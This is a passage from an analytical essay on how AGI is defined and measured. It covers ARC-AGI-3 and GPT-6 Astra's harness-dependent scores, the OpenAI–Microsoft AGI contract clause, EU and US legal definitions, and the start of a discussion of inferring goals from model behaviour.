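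The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and his co-authors for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to whether AI has it can be both yes and no. The slip is more serious because Chen and his co-authors start by defining AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Those tasks include remembering next month what a client said today, which a large part of office work depends on. Their argument better supports the claim that language models have a general kind of intelligence than the claim that the models meet this definition.

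### Whether ability tests also measure agency

A breadth definition is supposed to leave agency out, but some of the abilities on these lists are hard to test without it.

Planning is the easiest ability to separate from agency. In one sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues, the system must plan a 14-day trip with seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest, where the traveller must meet a friend between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are to and from London. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14, with each travel day counting for both cities. Karnofsky's tool could produce this itinerary without having goals of its own. However, a written question can't show whether the system would notice that the flight to Bucharest had been cancelled and change the plan.

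Adaptation already requires agency in the thin engineering sense. The adaptation task uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. Each choice affects what the player sees next, and a good player chooses cards that help identify the rule. GPT-5 did not get the point for adaptation.

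Memory involves some agency. Hendrycks and colleagues include in memory storage the ability to learn a user's preferences and corrections and apply them "consistently and unprompted over time". For example, a user might tell an assistant in January never to book flights before nine, and expect it to remember in June. That is an assigned goal that persists across tasks. Burnell and colleagues include a similar ability, remembering to carry out a planned action at the right moment. GPT-5's score of zero for storage therefore partly reflects a failure to retain assigned goals, and fixing this would make the model both more general and more persistent.

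Learning also involves choices. Burnell and colleagues test whether a system learns from the consequences of its actions and stops studying what it already knows. Morris and colleagues think a general system must be able to learn new skills and recognise when to ask for help. Branwen counted these small decisions as agency, and a system that couldn't make them would be less capable.

The hardest case is "goal setting and maintenance", which Burnell and colleagues list first among the executive functions. A tester could ask a system to make a struggling shop profitable and see whether it chooses sensible intermediate goals, such as finding out which products lose money, but these would all serve the tester's goal. To test whether the system has an agenda of its own, the tester would have to assign no goal and watch what it did, which would leave no definition of success to score it against.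 This is a good reason to treat an agenda as a propensity, as Burnell and colleagues treat a system's values and its willingness to take risks, and to study it separately.

The separation isn't perfect, because propensities can affect scores. Suppose two systems are equally able to run the shop, but one stops to ask permission before every purchase. On a test where nobody can answer, the cautious system will look less capable. Clear instructions can reduce this effect, but only a test in which the system acts over many steps will reveal it. Interactive benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 measure more of what a general system has to do than written questions can, and they make it harder to score breadth without scoring some agency.

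## ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Tests like those of Hendrycks and colleagues measure what a system can already do. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) objects that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with enough data or built-in knowledge.

François Chollet, then at Google, described a hypothetical program that plays a video game by finding the stored situation most like the present one and repeating the action stored with it. With unlimited recordings it could play any video game well, but it would fail in a situation unlike any it had stored. His real example was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But it could only play a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public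 release ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for a machine whose skill came from its engineers or training data.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how new the tasks were. Each task contributes roughly:

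task value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Task value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. Priors are the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples. Chollet expresses priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as fractions of the information in the shortest good solution. He measures that information with Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do for their environments.

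Suppose two systems learn a card game equally well. Task value and skill are both 1, generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and both systems start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.9 because it has to receive much of the same information repeatedly, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A system that could already play perfectly would score about zero, because it would have nothing left to work out.

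This directly challenges defining AGI by function approximation. Chollet writes that "intelligence is not curve-fitting", since the simplest rule that fits past examples may fail on the next one. In his illustration, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The rule "true if positive" fits both, but it gives the wrong answer if −0.1 turns out to be "true". A program that kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

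Chollet doesn't claim that this definition is the only correct one, and he accepts that measuring skill is fine for anyone who only wants the task done. An employer may not care whether a model needed a billion examples to learn accounting, but should care if next year's accounts will look different. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole everyday notion reduces to it.

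### Games without instructions

In Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 used harder rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, came to suspect that AI models had been trained on many similar puzzles. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of the colours, although the prompt did not mention the numbering or the benchmark.

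The foundation describes its replacement benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers, familiar pictures or instructions. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 environments, 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less.

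One environment, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer has to experiment to learn how to move, what the guards do and what completes a level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra handled the maze when it could also write and run code. Astra wrote one program to navigate the maze, a second for the combat rules and a third to model the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

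The score compares the number of actions a system takes, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among people who completed the level:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
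| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 160 | 6.25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted average is 4/15, or 26.7 per cent, although the system completed four of the five levels. The score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15. The final result is the average over all environments.

Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The statement that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore does not mean that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

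### Finding a goal that someone else set

The foundation lists four abilities that the games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In its description of goal-setting, the agent has to decide what to aim for from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues", which sounds like having an agenda. But the prompt given to every model at the benchmark's release includes the words "Your goal is to win."

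The designers also decided what counts as winning in each game, and the system has to discover this without being told. It then pursues that goal through many moves and adjusts when a plan fails, so it is goal-directed. However, the designers assigned the goal, and it lasts only until the game ends.

ARC-AGI-3 comes very close to testing Will Conner's requirement that a general intelligence form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. An oracle that answered one question and stopped would fail the benchmark.

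The score provides almost no evidence about whether a system has its own agenda. A system that preferred arranging the blocks in pretty patterns would do badly, while one with a secret long-term aim could play as well as one with none. Chollet's formal definition also leaves this open. It assumes that the system tries to become skilled, but it doesn't model why. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the definition as indifferent to autonomous goal-setting, and adds that the definition doesn't settle whether doing well when prompted is enough.

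### From half a per cent to 99.9

All the results below are for the private set that the foundation uses to test companies' models.

| Model | Date | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | ARC Prize's minimal setup | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | ARC Prize's minimal setup | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
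| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first figure, from the April revision of the foundation's paper, was the best result when the benchmark was released. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives the second. Astra's results came out on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched it.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. Models like Astra also produce private reasoning before they reply, and the Provider Adapter preserves this reasoning from one request to the next. When the record of a game gets too long, the adapter replaces the older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

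OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's software before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software discarded private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games.

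Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the private set, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison uses Astra's score on the Standard harness, 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large jump from Sol's.

Better memory also mattered more than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness at maximum effort. If the "none" setting leaves little private reasoning to preserve, compaction must account for much of the difference.

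### Whether the model or the system is the candidate

The foundation originally held that a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding", and it had good reason to be strict. In early tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the model scored zero on another game with or without the harness. The harness contained strategies that its designers had worked out from a few public games, so the high score partly reflected their own problem-solving.

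That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, because it contains no strategy for these games. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its ordinary products, and any developer can turn them on. The people who set the human baseline could also remember the game from one move to the next.

Chollet's 2019 definition also favours testing the whole system. In his framework, an intelligent system updates its internal state after every step of learning, so software that deletes part of that state between steps makes the learner a different system. A defender of the Standard harness could answer that knowing what to write down is part of intelligence, and ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. That is reasonable to ask of a model but an odd condition for general intelligence, as David Duffy's comparison with Korsakoff's syndrome suggests.

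The candidate for AGI is the model together with its harness, and a claim about "Astra" is incomplete unless it specifies both the harness and the environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which includes ARC-AGI-3 among its tests, treats a game as a different environment if its description is changed or its images are removed, even though the underlying puzzle is the same.

If whole systems count, harness included, and a perfect score proves AGI, then Claude Opus 5 would be AGI too. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, although the model scored about 30 per cent in ARC Prize's own setup.

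### Fewer actions than people

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines. It also found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. This looks much more like learning a game than looking up a stored answer.

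Even so, Astra has not shown human efficiency by Chollet's full definition. The benchmark measures experience within a game, but the definition also adjusts for priors, the knowledge a system starts with, and nobody has measured how much of what Astra learned in training was relevant to these games. Chollet wanted a fair test to assume only the basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and space, and he advised against using it on systems with more extensive priors. A model trained on a large share of everything people have written has more. Using unfamiliar games reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Human testers also bring a lifetime of experience, including with video games, so the comparison is less lopsided than the strict definition implies.

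The score does not include computing cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses. This difference matters to a business deciding whether to use Astra or hire people, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, because prices can fall without any change in how a system learns.

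### The "AGI era"

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to around then, and perhaps to Astra itself. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets faster than people.

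Brockman was describing broad and fairly autonomous competence, without committing to a definition. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials didn't formally claim AGI, and applies the definition in the company's charter, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, which is far from enough to show that it meets this definition. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" without defining the term.

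ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It declined to call Astra AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas its definition covers *any* human skill, including ones such as running a school or raising a child, where the goals are disputed and the results take years to appear. ARC Prize did not retreat to this position after a machine had passed the test. Semafor had reported in April that Chollet would regard any rapid rise in scores as real progress towards AGI, which is a weaker claim than saying AGI has arrived, and ARC Prize still makes it.

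Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires the full range of abilities of a well-educated adult. ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of that range and does not test memory that lasts from one day to the next, GPT-5's most serious gap. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for then turning to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. If so, he was using two definitions, and a system could meet the first long before the second. Forrester's own verdict that AGI is "just barely competent" allows for grades of AGI, as Morris and colleagues' levels do.

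In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus as saying that multiple reports suggest GPT-6 Astra is "a genuine advance". He also felt vindicated to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of the world, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, set the standard at matching *all* human cognitive capabilities, and was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but the standard is severe, since most adults lack some ability that a child would expect them to have. His better point is that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that the "general" in AGI may mean there can never be a single test.

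Results on broader collections of tests support him. Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but TNW reports that both models scored 61 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These scores are from an old version of the index, which the firm has since rebuilt with harder tasks.

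Separately, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised OpenAI for repeatedly revising figures in its launch post. They called this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. For ARC-AGI-3, a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6 per cent and the published post gave about 99.9. ARC Prize's results include both, the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better setting. The choice of harness, which moves the score by 37 points, bears on whether Astra is AGI, but this difference of roughly 1.3 points does not.

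Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim without offering a rival definition. She argued that no definition is stable enough for anyone to judge whether Astra meets it, and that a high score shows only strong performance on that test. Her argument goes a little too far, because one can check Astra against any particular definition and find, for instance, that nobody has shown that it meets ARC Prize's. But it is a fair criticism of announcing AGI without choosing a definition.

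The disagreement had not narrowed when Live Science published *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. By then, OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although the company's charter defines it.

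## AGI in OpenAI's charter, its Microsoft contract and the law

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems must be able to beat people at most kinds of work with little direction, but they don't need goals of their own. For example, a company might tell a system in January to keep its books for the year. If the system does this better than an accountant would, without anyone prompting each step, that counts towards the definition even though the company set the goal. The plural "systems" also allows for a collection of services like Drexler's, so the charter doesn't require a unified agent.

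OpenAI has not always included autonomy in its descriptions of AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and a system that only answered questions could meet that description. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the company's public definition as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. This version is easily mistaken for the charter's, but it omits autonomy, excludes physical work and requires a system only to match humans, not outperform them.

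The charter's wording matters because OpenAI attached promises to it. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. It suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Estimating that chance requires deciding what would count as success, and the charter doesn't assign that decision to anyone outside OpenAI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps AGI in the company's mission but doesn't define it.

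### What someone would have to measure

Anyone applying the charter's definition would first have to decide what "most" work means. An imaginary economy, for example, might have three kinds of paid work.

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Share of wages | Does the AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual and care work | 55% | 40% | No |
| Office work | 35% | 40% | Yes |
| Specialist professions | 10% | 20% | Yes |

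An AI that outperformed people at work accounting for 60 per cent of wages but only 45 per cent of hours would be AGI if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. Neither measure includes looking after one's own children, which is valuable but unpaid.

Another problem with counting by wages is that automation changes prices. Suppose competition between AI companies cuts the price of the automated work by nine-tenths, and customers buy no more of it than before. Work that used to be worth 60 units out of 100 is now worth 6 out of 46, or 13 per cent. The system would no longer count as AGI, only because its work had become cheaper. The obvious remedy is to value all work at the prices of a particular year, as statisticians do when they measure economic growth.

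It also matters whether one counts tasks or whole jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap may come from how the questions were worded, but the two milestones sound similar enough that most readers would expect similar dates.

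The charter's definition also leaves open which humans the systems must outperform. These humans could be average workers or the best in their field, working with or without AI. An accountant who uses a language model may outperform both the model and an accountant who doesn't. Most employers would also prefer a system that drafts contracts as good as a human's at a hundredth of the price, but "outperform" might refer only to quality.

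Autonomy is easier to measure than whether a system has an agenda. Testers could record how often a person has to step in during jobs long enough for something to go wrong. But the charter doesn't specify how few interventions would make a system "highly" autonomous, and a rate acceptable for sorting invoices would be too high for surgery.

These choices could easily decide whether a real system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and tests it against several families of definitions. It reaches no verdict under definitions based on economic value, like the charter's, because a verdict would require evidence that AI is actually replacing human labour.

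### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on this definition, because they would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft invested $1 billion. The arrangement was meant to let investors pay for the research and profit from what came before AGI, while AGI itself would remain with an organisation whose stated duty was to humanity.

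The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in the charter's words, except that it uses the singular "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has "systems". Read literally, the singular might exclude a collection of services, though a court might well have read it less strictly.

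Fortune reported that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. That gave it leverage, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal that some OpenAI executives thought they were close to declaring AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called such self-proclaimed milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

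By then the two companies had reportedly agreed on a financial test. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described an undisclosed 2023 agreement. As Willison quotes it, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on whether this replaced the charter's wording. The Decoder says the profit test was added to the requirement that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, which would have made AGI harder to declare.

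A profit threshold is absurd as a theory of intelligence but makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the reported threshold was the amount needed to pay them in full, so Microsoft couldn't lose its rights before OpenAI could pay them. The clause may also have threatened Microsoft less than is commonly thought. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

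OpenAI (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025, under which OpenAI would still declare AGI but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The companies kept this arrangement for six months. The table compares it with the terms they announced on 27 April 2026.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
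| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI winds down transfers, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |

The October terms had already removed the most drastic consequence of declaring AGI, since Microsoft would keep its licence afterwards. But OpenAI still stood to gain from a verified declaration, because its revenue-share payments would eventually stop. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) puts these at 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue from product sales. Microsoft had one reason to welcome a declaration, which would end the limits on computing power for any models it made by using OpenAI's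 technology to develop AGI itself.

In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. The April statement from Microsoft (2026) doesn't mention AGI. It provides for payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Irish Times reports explicitly that the clause was removed, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for renegotiating was that OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft thought this might breach the existing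 contract.

### Why a contract needs a definition that outsiders can verify

A contract term is verifiable if a third party, such as a judge or arbitrator, can establish from evidence whether someone has met it. It isn't enough for both parties to know the truth, because the one who would lose money can deny it.

In farm insurance, for example, making the test for a payout easier to check can move it further from what the farmer cares about. If a policy pays out after "a bad harvest", the farmer and the insurer can argue about how bad the harvest was and whether the farmer looked after the crop. Some insurers instead pay when a particular weather station records less than, say, 200 millimetres of rain between April and July. Anyone can check the record, and neither side controls the weather. But a farmer can lose a crop to hail in a wet year and receive nothing.

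The history of the AGI clause shows the same trade-off. The charter's wording is close to what OpenAI cared about, but it leaves all the choices about hours, wages and comparison groups to whoever applies it. Two companies with opposite interests in whether a system counts as AGI would make those choices differently, and each could defend its choices in good faith.

Profits are easier to check because auditors examine them every year. But a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements, or it could give AGI away and earn nothing. The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so auditors would have to rely on a forecast of what the company's systems could earn.

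Using an expert panel is an improvement because it takes the final decision away from an interested party, but it doesn't supply a definition that experts would apply in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 little more than half the available marks, while Chen and his co-authors think that the best language models already have general intelligence. If a panel had to interpret the charter's wording, the choice of members could determine the verdict. The panel's published role was also limited to checking a declaration by OpenAI, so it could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early but not from withholding a declaration.

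Microsoft's licence runs until the end of 2032, a date both companies can verify without agreeing on what counts as AGI. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times. When Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" in September 2026, no payment to Microsoft depended on whether he was right. But a fixed date does not serve the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of commercial use, because Microsoft may sell any AGI that OpenAI builds before the licence expires.

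### General-purpose models in European and American law

Lawmakers who want to regulate broadly capable AI have the same difficulty, because a company must be able to tell whether a law applies to it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not use the term AGI. It defines these models as ones that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. This definition is based on breadth, and its threshold is low enough that ordinary language models meet it easily. It does not require autonomy or compare models with humans.

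The EU AI Act's phrase "significant generality" is no more precise than "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, so European regulators also consider how much computation was used to train a model. The European Commission's guidelines treat more than 10^23 arithmetic operations as an indication that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has capabilities powerful enough to pose systemic risk, and its developer has additional duties such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents.

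A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the higher threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take 1.08 × 10^25, just above it. The threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts and a regulator can check it afterwards, although it doesn't neatly separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

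Because such a crude measure produces errors, the Act treats it only as a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, the data and computation used to train it, its number of users and its results on capability tests. Under those tests, the annex mentions the model's ability to learn new tasks, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

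Under the EU's AI Act, autonomy helps determine how dangerous a general model might be, but not whether it is general. Morris and colleagues similarly separate capability from autonomy. This separation is more useful to a regulator than the charter's definition, which combines the two. A very broad model that only answered questions would fall outside the charter's definition, but it would still fall under the AI Act, and it might still give someone instructions for making a weapon.

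The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a US federal law, also defines AI in a way that can cover such a system without calling it AGI. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which means that people set the goals. A system with its own agenda would still fit, because it only has to be *able* to work towards objectives that people give it, but the definition doesn't distinguish it from a system without one.

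The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 mentions AGI as something for a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI to forecast and prepare for. Planners can work with a rough idea of AGI, as they do with future wars, because no company's rights depend on when they decide that AGI has arrived.

### Who benefits from a definition

The history of the Microsoft clause fits a more general complaint about the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as the field's overall goal. It describes six "traps", starting with the illusion of consensus. People who use the same word assume that they share a goal, so they never discuss whether they do. For example, an investor, a laboratory and a minister can all favour AGI when the investor wants profits, the laboratory a scientific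 theory and the minister better hospitals.

In a second trap, the goal lottery, incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal without enough scientific or social merit to justify it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the charter as an example because it measures success by economic value. They regard the reported $100 billion threshold as a stark departure even from that measure, and doubt that a focus on profit will lead to the most useful products, especially for minorities. They also warn of "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers exploit a vague goal to pursue their own aims, and outsiders believe a system has achieved something it hasn't.

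They extend this criticism beyond companies. They say Legg and Hutter's measure presumes value-neutrality, because it treats a choice about what is worth achieving as purely technical. This objection has some merit, since the measure's scores depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. They are also wary of Chollet's benchmarks, because any well-publicised test encourages companies to chase the top score.

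The contract is good evidence that people with money at stake care about definitions. It is weaker evidence that definitions simply serve whoever writes them, because OpenAI benefited from a low threshold and Microsoft from a high one, and the wording they agreed on was a compromise. People outside the two companies had no part in it, and that exclusion is closer to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to.

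*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that an author with a stake in a definition can still write a good one, but compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which people would have reason to distrust even if it were technically sound. It therefore proposes auditing definitions as well as comparing their content. An auditor would ask who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the definition.

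These questions work well on the examples above. Under the original Microsoft contract, the company that stood to gain from declaring AGI also had the power to declare it. In October 2025 the job of certifying AGI passed to a panel, but the two companies could still revise the rules, and they later abolished the panel without having to consult anyone else. Elected legislators and national governments wrote the AI Act's definition, and the Commission can adjust the computing threshold through a public procedure. That doesn't make the threshold a good measure of danger, but its critics know whom to ask for a change.

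The audit is still a proposal. Its author selected the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and acknowledges that others still need to test whether they would give the same scores. The audit also doesn't remove the need to choose a definition, since even a strictly independent body could adopt a useless one.

### Whether a contested term can still be useful

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and improve its definition. This is partly because "intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that people will project hopes and fears onto the term however carefully researchers define it. They do credit Morris and colleagues with bringing the disagreements into the open, and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they would prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines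 and from the people the technology affects.

Researchers can cooperate without agreeing on a definition. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer studied a natural history museum in Berkeley where professional zoologists, amateur collectors and trappers worked together although they wanted different things from the animals. They called the groups' shared specimens and maps "boundary objects", meaning things definite enough for everyone to recognise but loose enough for each group to use in its own way. The term AGI has worked in a somewhat similar way. Goertzel and Pennachin's book used it to name the work of researchers who had little in common except dissatisfaction with programs that could do only one thing.

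Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede part of this. They object to treating a contested term as though everyone agreed on it, but they don't think contested concepts are always a problem. They cite an argument that disagreement about "privacy" is desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology and society change.

Even so, coordination is not always a benefit, because a shared name can attract money and talented people to a poor goal as easily as to a good one, and work that doesn't fit the name may struggle to get either. The reply also applies only when nobody has to decide whether the name fits. The museum's trappers and zoologists could disagree about why a specimen mattered and still put it in the same drawer. OpenAI and Microsoft could work together on the same terms for years, but only as long as neither needed to know whether AGI had been achieved.

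## Whether broadly capable models have goals of their own

Researchers have to infer a model's goals from what it does and, where they can, from what happens inside it. Developers don't write goals directly into a model's parameters, and a model trained on human writing can describe ambitions that it never acts on. It is therefore harder to verify a model's goals than to check whether a company has earned $100 billion.

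### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the everyday way of attributing goals to things the intentional stance. A person taking this stance treats something as if it had beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, assumes that it wants to win and will notice an undefended queen. This works far better than predicting the next move from the computer's circuits. On Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

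MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They calculate how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision:

score = max over β of E[ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

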